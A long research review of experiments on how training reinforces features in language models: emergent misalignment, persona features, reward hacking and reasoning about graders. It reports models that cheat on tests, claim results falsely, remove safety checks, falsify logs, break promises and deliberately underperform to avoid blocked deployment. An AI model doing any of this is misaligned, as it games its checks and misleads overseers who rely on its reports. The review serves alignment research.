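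Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, thinks it supports the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to an action as well as the action itself. The result is narrower, because training reinforced the written reasoning directly and the experiment did not measure any unwritten computation. One reader suggested that a small change in reasoning could outweigh the honest answers because the model already tends to make its answers consistent with its reasoning, so thinking about cheating more often would lead it to cheat more often. The experimenters think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

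### From insecure code to malicious answers

Betley and colleagues found a much broader spread in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although nothing like this appeared in the training data. Emergent misalignment means that training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to broad misbehaviour elsewhere.

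The most widely quoted rate, about 20 per cent, overstates how often it happened. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that this rate came from eight questions that the original team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control datasets, secure code and insecure code presented as educational, neither of which produced the broad change. The second control shows that flawed code is not enough to cause it. A programmer who inserts a flaw without mentioning it resembles a malicious character, while one who supplies a flawed example for a class does not, and the model apparently learned from that difference. Inoculation prompting, in which developers request the bad behaviour during training, relies on the same idea.

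These models learned by imitation, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. During training, the model gave increasingly malicious answers to unrelated questions. A reward carries much less information than a complete answer to imitate, so it could hardly have conveyed a malicious character in detail. Most of what spread must therefore already have been in the model.

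The same team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not cause broad misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, so the effect does not depend on obviously malicious training answers.

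### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the features behind this change. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a dictionary of features, and theirs for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 whose activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested each by adding its direction to the original model's activations. They also subtracted promising directions from the misaligned models' activations. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly.

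The most powerful feature was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on prompts that tried to get around a model's safeguards by asking it to play a role. The researchers called it the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in fine-tuned models. Among the models they tested, the rise in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

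Several of the other features were related to sarcasm, and the features had different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a satire feature did lead to factual errors. A single misalignment score therefore combines several behaviours that training can strengthen by different amounts.

The rules for simple networks suggest how a narrow reward could strengthen such a feature. While learning from human text, the model acquires features for many characters, with readouts that make each character's typical words more likely. When training favours bad medical advice, the toxic persona feature's readout already points in the rewarded direction, so training makes the feature more active. Other readouts carry the increase to answers about money or politics. Training reinforces the persona feature directly because it helps produce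 the bad advice, and the malicious answers on other subjects are a correlated response.

Steering shows that a feature can control behaviour, but not that fine-tuning depended on it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested for this dependence by removing a small group of persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, and broad misalignment did not develop. When the researchers instead removed the same number of random directions, 27.5 per cent of answers were misaligned, almost exactly as many as with no removal. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misalignment that increased with the amount added.

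The control is incomplete because the random directions may have carried less of the model's total activity, and removing a large share of that activity could improve the answers for some unrelated reason.

The researchers also removed the persona directions from each gradient step, leaving the activations alone, but this changed nothing. A likely explanation is that the persona feature can grow without any weight change along its own direction. If weights already connect an earlier feature to the persona feature, strengthening the earlier one strengthens both. Blocking the most obvious update to a feature may therefore not stop training from reinforcing it.

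### Spread from reward hacking

Deliberately rewarding bad advice is artificial, but a model can also learn to cheat because its grader fails to detect it. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that learned to exploit weak tests on programming tasks and did so about 80 per cent of the time by the end of training. A comparison model, trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader, almost never tried to cheat. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating.

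None of these models gave a misaligned answer on the main test. On more specific tests, however, the cheating models more often claimed results they could only have obtained with tools they lacked, and more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of a goal. During training, these false claims became more common in the cheating o3-mini and less common in the strictly graded one. The toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its honest counterpart, though less active than in models trained on bad advice.

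The behaviour that spread most clearly resembled the cheating itself. When the researchers repeated their search on the cheating GPT-4o, they found a feature that was highly active in conversations where one character deceives another, and adding its direction increased the false claims. Training on bad advice and training on cheating may therefore strengthen different mixtures of features, even though both reward something dishonest.

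Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reports a broader spread. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, through documents or prompts, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. As it learned to hack the tasks, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about malicious goals and sabotage code. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted more independently, so good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence that nothing has spread. A model's starting knowledge can also affect how it learns to cheat and how it generalises.

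### Why the general change is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, trained models to give bad medical advice but behave well elsewhere. They penalised changes to the model's answers on other subjects, measured by the KL divergence, which compares two sets of output probabilities. This gave them a narrow solution to compare with the general one, in which the model behaves badly on other subjects too.

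The general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. It achieved a lower training loss for the same size of change to the model, and random disturbances increased its loss less. The narrow solution existed, but training without the penalty found the general one.

A small calculation shows how gradient descent can produce this preference. Suppose two numbers represent each prompt, one for what it shares with all prompts and one for its medical content. A medical prompt is (1, 0.5) and an unrelated prompt is (1, 0). The score for a bad answer is a weighted sum of the two numbers. Both weights start at zero, and training pushes the score on medical prompts towards 1.

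Every gradient step changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 0.5, because the gradient on each weight is proportional to its input. Training stops at weights of 0.8 and 0.4, which give the medical prompt a score of 1. The unrelated prompt then scores 0.8, and no training example lowers it. A narrow solution needs weights of 0 and 2, which are more than twice as far from the starting point. It is also less stable, since a disturbance one-tenth the size of the weights can change its medical score by 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the general solution.

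The result depends on how much the prompts have in common. If the medical prompt were (0.5, 1) and the unrelated prompt (0.5, 0) instead, the same training would give the unrelated prompt a score of only 0.2. The KL penalty works like adding unrelated prompts with a target of zero to the original data, which have none.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured this kind of overlap in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the activations for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more closely its shift after fine-tuning resembled theirs. In a middle layer, the overlap accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in that resemblance, compared with about 3 per cent for random directions. In the last layer, the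 overlap accounted for only 26 per cent.

Similar shifts in activations do not necessarily produce equally harmful answers. But Zhang and colleagues could explain 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in harmfulness between questions using activations recorded before fine-tuning. The rest must depend partly on the training data, since different datasets affected different questions.

Changing the learning-rate schedule did not lead to a narrower solution. On the larger sets of questions, when one run had a lower training loss than another, its alignment score was never more than about 4 points higher out of 100. The tests covered one model and one dataset, but they fit the finding that a narrow solution needs some pressure beyond the training examples.

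### Why the misbehaviour appears late

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps while training them on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the last copy that showed no significant misalignment had already learned, on average, 93 per cent of the coding task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the answers began to get worse after step 8 of 40. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned the task.

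A single shift shared by both behaviours could produce this delay, which seems surprising if the general change is the easiest one to learn. In the invented example below, training adds the same amount to the scores for insecure code and for a malicious answer to an unrelated question, but the malicious answer starts from a much lower score because the model strongly favours harmless answers.

| Amount added to both scores | Chance of insecure code | Chance of a malicious answer |
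|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 98% | 50% |

By the third row, the model has learned most of the task, but most of the misbehaviour appears later. The underlying change grows steadily throughout. Between the last two rows, the training loss falls from 0.13 to 0.02, although the coding rate rises by only ten percentage points. This matches Zhang and colleagues' observation that, in most cases, misalignment increases roughly with the logarithm of the reduction in training loss.

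Measurements inside GPT-4o also suggest that features can become more active before behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. When only 5 per cent of the examples were incorrect, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, but the model gave no misaligned answers in the test. Broad misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health examples or 75 per cent of the code examples were incorrect. Stopping training early may therefore leave a model that behaves well but in which such features are already more active. Schreiber and Goldstein's statistical significance tests could miss a small increase.

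### Which models are affected?

Training on insecure code often fails to cause emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 openly available models twice each, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned once. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that insecure code lowered alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models.

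The apparent size threshold does not apply to every kind of training data. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments with other harmful datasets, developed to produce a clearer effect, in which 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. Insecure code seems to trigger misalignment only weakly in small models, perhaps because they do not associate a security flaw with the kind of person who would hide one.

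A competing explanation is that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training and exposes behaviour that was already there. In support, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, though they acknowledge that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Training on ordinary data can also cause some broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found this even with the highest-rated chemistry answers from a public website, although the lowest-rated answers caused more.

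Erosion of safety training cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and so had much less safety training to lose. Training on bad advice misaligned this GPT-4o about as much as the standard one, and reinforcement learning made this o3-mini more misaligned than the standard version. Zhang and colleagues also compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions. Their answers usually differed in harmfulness, and their scores correlated only weakly across questions, at about 0.3. The comparison is imperfect because pretrained models do not follow instructions well, but it gives little support to the idea that fine-tuning merely restores the pretrained model's behaviour.

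### Realignment and response length

Emergent misalignment seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Retraining on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent, but the resulting model later wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had apparently suppressed the broad misbehaviour but left more of the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

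Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a flaw in their own version of this test. They first trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, which produced misalignment. Training on only 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove it. The model stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again, as though the safe examples had made it resistant.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. A network can easily detect an answer's length, and in the original data length distinguished safe from risky advice as well as content did. The experiment may therefore have reinforced a habit of answering at length, with effects that looked like a change in values.

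Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce an internal warning sign from earlier work, a sudden turn in the direction of the weight updates when misalignment appears. They saw one such turn, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour, and later updates fluctuated whether the model was becoming better or worse. This counts against that signal but does not contradict the steering experiments, because they did not measure or manipulate persona features.

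The basic effect therefore holds despite the criticism. Several teams have reproduced it, including the one that doubts its robustness, and comparisons with matched datasets of good answers show that fine-tuning itself is not the full cause. The case for a persona feature that exists before fine-tuning is also fairly strong, because researchers have added and subtracted it, and have blocked it during training. The evidence does not support the idea that every model will become broadly misaligned after any narrow bad training, or that a rate measured on one set of questions applies to others.

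Claims that misalignment is easy to reverse need the most caution. In other realignment experiments, researchers should match the good and bad examples in length and style before attributing a recovery to their content, and should test the model in more than one setting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can leave misbehaviour hidden until the context resembles the original training, so a model that answers general questions well may still misbehave when the prompt looks like a coding task.

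## Does training reinforce a model's concept of reward itself?

Training can strengthen the influence of a language model's concept of reward. In one OpenAI training run, an automatic grader scored the model's answers. Later versions of the model were more likely than earlier ones to do what they predicted the grader would reward, even when users or developers preferred something else. However, no experiment has yet shown that a model values reward for its own sake.

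### A feature that always predicts reward

A feature that tracks what the grader will score highly has an advantage over almost any other. Suppose the left-or-right agent now plays ten games equally often, and in every situation one move earns 1 and the other earns 0. Each game has its own task feature, such as the direction of the coin, which is +1 or −1 in that game and 0 in the others. In all ten games, a grader feature is +1 when moving right would score higher and −1 when moving left would. While the agent is undecided, each task feature receives a credit of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and the grader feature receives 0.25. No feature with activity between −1 and +1 could receive more, because the grader feature always has the same sign as the difference in reward.

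Mistakes by the grader increase this advantage. In CoinRun, a few levels with a misplaced coin favoured the coin feature, which always predicted reward, over the wall feature, which usually did. With a faulty grader, the feature for the intended task is like the wall feature, because it fails to predict the reward whenever the grader rewards a wrong answer. The grader feature still predicts the reward in those cases.

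But training can reinforce the grader feature only if the network computes it strongly enough. If its activity were ±0.1 instead of ±1, its credit would fall to 0.025, and after one training step it would contribute only a tenth as much to the agent's choice as the task feature for the current game. If the network doesn't represent a grader, there is no such feature to reinforce.

### Turner's argument

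In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that trained agents will usually not pursue reward as their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward explicitly.

He imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot tidies, its network processes information about rubbish, bins and its own movements. The reward strengthens those computations, so the robot gets better at tidying. Later the robot may learn that the button triggers the updates to its network. But training has never reinforced choosing actions for the sake of the button, so this knowledge need not change what the robot does. A robot that cared about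 tidying would even have a reason not to press the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press it again instead of tidying.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that earn high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours earning reward. This argument requires the match to be perfect, so it fails when the grader makes mistakes.

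The essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it. Turner corrected this claim in November 2022 because it is not true of policy gradients in general. In the corrected version, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which shapes the network's computations. This makes it more plausible that training could strengthen a reward concept, since a feature with no influence at first can still gain it.

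Turner also allowed that training on many kinds of task might reinforce reward-directed thinking in all of them, while each task-specific skill is useful in only a few, as in the ten-game example. He expected intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree, but as a secondary motive. He had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

### A reply and a revision

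A reader replied under the essay that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by selecting actions it expects to earn reward than by simply trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the first approach over time. The reader added that reward and task completion differ in ordinary training unless developers take extraordinary care to make the reward perfect, so the agent would not need to encounter an unusual situation to learn the difference.

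Turner responded that an agent learns only from the experiences it has, and might avoid experiences that would change its values. For example, an agent trained to collect raspberries for a reward of 1 might avoid a blueberry with a reward of 100, because eating it would make the agent seek blueberries. Another reader objected that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the larger reward, and that a sensible planner would pursue it. Each side assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether predicted reward already guides the agent's choices. If it does, the agent takes the blueberry, and if some other value guides them, the agent avoids it.

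Turner has since narrowed his claim. He distinguishes reward optimisation, where a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, from specification gaming, where it finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring answer. "Reward hacking" can refer to either, and he considers nearly all the reward hacking observed in language models so far to be specification gaming. His essay was about reward optimisation, so frequent cheating on tests does not by itself refute it.

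Turner has also withdrawn his argument that an agent's main goals form early in training, before it has a concept of reward, much as people come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. That text also describes advanced AIs as trying to maximise reward, and models may imitate the stereotype. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

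A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training text. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. An experimenter can tell these possibilities apart only by changing the situation and seeing what the model does. The three explanations in the table lead to different predictions.

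| Change in the situation | If the model values reward for itself | If reward is a means to another goal | If the behaviour is a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader starts to reward the opposite choice | It switches | It switches | It carries on as before |
| The score no longer has any consequences | It still seeks a high score | It stops seeking a high score | It carries on as before |
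| It can get the score without doing the task | It takes the score | It takes the score if that serves the other goal | It does the task in its usual way |

### Growing talk of graders

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had become more aware of being evaluated during part of its training. This part used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. Across checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from this period, the share of samples on alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although its training had included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

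*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) looks more broadly at metagaming, meaning reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as wondering whether hidden tests will check an answer. Metagaming increased on tests of both alignment and capability. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. When asked afterwards, the model was not significantly better at telling tests from real use, so it had apparently just become more inclined to think about evaluation.

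The increase also depended on which scores would prevent deployment. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, and it talked more about being evaluated as training went on. This increase did not appear in a version where scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment. A stock phrase repeated in every test would not produce that difference.

However, reasoning about a grader need not affect behaviour. In a test where the model could falsify its answers to a safety survey, it reasoned more about oversight and reward as training went on, but it behaved badly about as often at the end as at the start. Such reasoning could have spread because it accompanied other, useful reasoning, like "let me double-check" in the earlier example. OpenAI found that successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments during this period,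 so the increase did not simply come from successful cheating.

Later training reduced this reasoning much more in one test than in another. Between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3, metagaming fell from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent in a test with an impossible coding task, and from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent in a test about falsifying logs. Misbehaviour in the log test also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI cannot yet say whether the model began behaving well for the intended reasons or merely stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

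A critic has argued that metagaming is a poorly defined category. In the critic's view, any capable model will infer where its input came from, and the boundary between the story and the outside world may exist only in the experimenter's mind. A model that reasons about whether it should consider the grader is already metagaming. In one of the study's examples, the model was asked whether developers were overseeing its behaviour, a question it could hardly answer without reasoning about oversight. One of the study's researchers agreed that the definition could be better, but pointed to clearer cases, such as a model that reasons about a monitor the task never mentions. The study also states that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

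The same critic distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes instilled by training. In everyday coding, a model may acknowledge that a user dislikes exaggerated claims of success and then keep making them. A model that adapted to please whoever was judging it would stop, so this looks more like habit. But the critic accepts that models also adapt to what they believe a grader rewards. The remaining dispute is over how much of their behaviour outside test-like tasks this adaptation explains.

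### Implanting opposite beliefs

To find out whether a model's beliefs about the grader affect its actions, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed those beliefs and compared the results. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The method has five steps:

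1. Choose a harmless matter of style with two options, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code.
2. Describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards one option and another party, such as the users, prefers the other. A language model turns each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
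4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
5. Count how often each copy uses each option. If both copies tend to choose the option their documents say the grader rewards, the model sides with the grader.

The measure is a difference in log-odds, where a rate r has log-odds of log(r/(1 − r)):

grader gap = log-odds of single quotes when the grader rewards them − log-odds of single quotes when the grader rewards double quotes

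In both cases the other party prefers the opposite of what the grader rewards. Log-odds make it easier to compare choices that a model already makes almost always or almost never.

The documents describe what each party prefers but never how an AI model behaves, so the model cannot copy an example. Højmark and colleagues used training instead of a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test. In one trial, a model chose the users' preference because it thought the real graders would reward that choice.

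The documents include an opposing party because a model that reads only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing, and follow the grader to serve them. A model made a similar inference in early trials with only one party. It was trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. When the documents say that users want the opposite, following the grader no longer looks like a way of serving them.

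Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users on average. The original model already tended to favour the grader, and this version had learned its new preference least well. Changes in the gap are therefore easier to interpret than its absolute size.

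They then tested four checkpoints from the o3 training run, using three matters of style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and a fictional European law, which required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew over training against each of the other three parties. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, but they should have grown too if later checkpoints had merely become better at learning from documents. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some of the longer ones.

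A further experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders demanded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

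| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to this 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to deceive. It became much more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but stayed about as dishonest when only the leadership wanted honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

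Training that rewarded cheating also increased the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning. On one matter of style, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. The difference rose from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another openly available model. The documents never mentioned the methods these models used to cheat, so the models had learned something broader than those methods.

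These results are good evidence against a fixed habit, because a habit of using double quotes would not reverse when the grader's supposed preference did. The model might still have learned a general rule of following the grader, without any further aim. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, their definition also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else, since both would switch when the grader's preference changed.

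The method also doesn't show what changed inside the network. A later checkpoint might have a more detailed concept of graders, so that documents about them affect it more, or that concept might have a stronger influence on its actions. The small changes in the other gaps rule out only a general improvement in learning from documents. The result also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The team had to refine the documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could simply mean that the documents had failed.

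Anthropic has looked for the concept of reward inside its own models, according to its published safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which a reader quotes in an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Anthropic found internal signs that the model expected a grader even when its written output did not mention one. Suppressing these representations made some rewarded behaviours less common and lowered the model's reward, so they had some causal influence, mostly on style and presentation. Making the training environments look more like ordinary use also changed the model's coding behaviour but reduced its awareness of graders modestly at most, so other features must support some of the same rewarded habits.

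### Does knowledge of the grader come before hacking?

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked a model's understanding of its grader as the model learned to cheat. They call this understanding PRIME and divide it into three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the grader will accept it, and identifying how a wrong solution could still earn reward.

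The study's main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an openly available coding model. Its reward came from an incomplete set of tests with known weaknesses. A complete set, which did not affect the reward, measured whether its solutions worked. The share of solutions that passed the complete set peaked at 49 per cent and then fell to 12 per cent, while the share that cheated rose to about 65 per cent.

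The researchers measured each ability in three ways. They had other language models score the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems. They also showed each checkpoint the same finished solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and why. Finally, they looked for directions in the model's activations that corresponded to these judgements. The table gives the approximate training step at which each ability passed a fixed threshold.

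| Ability or behaviour | In the activations | In answers to direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the grader's verdict | 43 | 47 |
| Identifying how to exploit the grader | 96 | 103 |

All three abilities appeared before sustained hacking, which began at about step 164 and was defined as at least a quarter of solutions being cheats in two consecutive evaluations. Occasional cheating started earlier. In the paper's illustration, the model submits a cheating solution at step 40 and apparently believes it is correct. The model doesn't acknowledge in its reasoning until step 140 that the solution is wrong but will pass. The evidence therefore shows that the knowledge came before frequent hacking, but not that it came before the first hack. Early accidental successes may have taught the model about the grader's weaknesses.

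The knowledge still helped to predict later cheating. Beigi and colleagues measured how often a checkpoint showed all three abilities at once when asked about cheating solutions. Checkpoints that scored high on this measure but cheated less than 5 per cent of the time were cheating 37 per cent of the time 20 steps later. Those that scored low but already cheated 15 to 30 per cent of the time reached only 25 per cent. A developer who looked only at visible cheating would have wrongly expected the second group to cheat more later.

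At step 180, the researchers made copies of the model and changed the reward. When they fixed two of the grader's three known weaknesses, cheating shifted to the third. When they rewarded genuinely correct solutions, cheating fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps, but the model's knowledge score barely changed. After 80 steps of accurate rewards, they restored the faulty grader, and cheating returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

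These switches are weaker evidence about motives than the contrasting documents are. The copies kept receiving rewards after each change, so they could have learned a new way to cheat through ordinary reinforcement. A suppressed habit could also return quickly. In the document experiments, the models received no new rewards, so the difference between the two copies must have come from the documents.

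Beigi and colleagues also removed the three directions from the model's activations, which reduced cheating by 26 percentage points and lowered coding accuracy on a separate measure only from 61 to 59 per cent. This suggests that the model was using its knowledge of the grader when it cheated. But the removal also increased ordinary failures and reduced solutions that passed the faulty tests without cheating, so the directions supported other behaviour too. PRIME is knowledge that a model could use to satisfy the grader honestly or to cheat it, so measuring it does not show whether the model values reward.

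### Reward as an end or as a means

Turner proposes a stricter test for reward optimisation. A system would have to choose a higher reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time when it could not have both, in varied situations. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and to have acquired this tendency from ordinary reinforcement learning rather than from instructions or examples. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1 per cent of trials. This is evidence against a strong desire for reward in that model, but its harmlessness training may also have discouraged tampering.

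Some behaviour in OpenAI's tests suggests that a model can care about what a score leads to. When the released o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment, it deliberately underperformed in 10.8 per cent of samples, and its reasoning suggested that it did so partly because of the consequences for deployment. A model that valued the test score for its own sake would have no reason to do this. But o3 may have treated the stated test as fictional and tried to please a hidden grader that it expected to reward underperformance.

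The document method could separate the two motives more directly. Researchers could keep the grader's preferences the same and vary only whether its scores have any effect. For instance, they could train one copy of the model on documents saying that developers discard the scores unread. If that copy stopped siding with the grader, it probably sought reward as a means to something else. If it kept siding with the grader, it might value the score for its own sake or have a habit of following graders. To tell these apart, researchers would have to offer it a high score without the work.

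## Can developers change which features are reinforced?

Developers can change which features training reinforces without changing the reward or the labels. They can induce an unwanted trait from outside the weights during training, so that training changes the weights less to produce it, or they can restrict how each update changes the weights. Both approaches have worked in small experiments, but sometimes the trait returned when the model was given a cue from training, or it still developed but more slowly. Each experiment also tests how reinforcement works by changing one part of the update and checking whether the model learns something different.

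### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and remove it after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers to maths problems rewritten in capitalised Spanish. One copy was trained with the instruction to always respond in Spanish, and the other with the instruction to always use capitals. When a test prompt asked only for helpful, concise answers, the first copy wrote capitalised English 75 per cent of the time and the second wrote ordinary Spanish 96 per cent of the time. Neither kind of answer had appeared in training. The first result was less robust, and fell to 35 per cent when the prompt did not ask for concise answers.

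Requesting a bad behaviour in the training prompts may make a model less likely to show it later, because training then has to change the weights less. Suppose the model's score (log-odds) for the behaviour starts at −4, a probability of 1.8 per cent, and training on examples raises it to 4, a probability of 98 per cent. Without the request, the weight changes have to add 8 to the score. If the request adds 6, they have to add only 2. When the developer then removes the request, the score is −2, and the behaviour appears 12 per cent of the time instead of 98.

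Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same title, express this idea as a formula:

change in the trait without the request = k × (level the training data favour − level the request already elicits)

Here k measures how fully the learning carries over to prompts without the request. In the example, k is 1 and the change is 4 − 2 = 2. The measured k was consistently close to 1 for eight traits in GPT-4.1 mini.

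The formula predicts that the best requests are those that already elicit the behaviour before training. In four of five cases, the correlation between how strongly a request elicited the behaviour and how well it worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case is harder to explain, because no request made the Qwen2-7B base model cheat on coding problems before training. Yet after training on only cheating solutions, the model solved more problems correctly than before under two of the four requests. It may have learned to follow the request during training.

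Tan and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the request matters. They first taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on German answers. When the training instruction was "You are Alice", little of the training carried over, and the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When the instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to speak German as Bob too. The Alice instruction did not prevent this in a model that had not learned that Alice speaks German. The same design worked less well when Alice's trait was writing in capitals.

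A single request can also prevent a broad trait while leaving a narrow one. Tan and colleagues told models "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training them on insecure code. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the models still wrote insecure code after training. The effect of the wording is hard to predict. "You are evil" worked much less well. In an experiment by Wichers and colleagues on models that agree with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was far more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Requests to praise the user reduced praise but generally did not reduce agreement.

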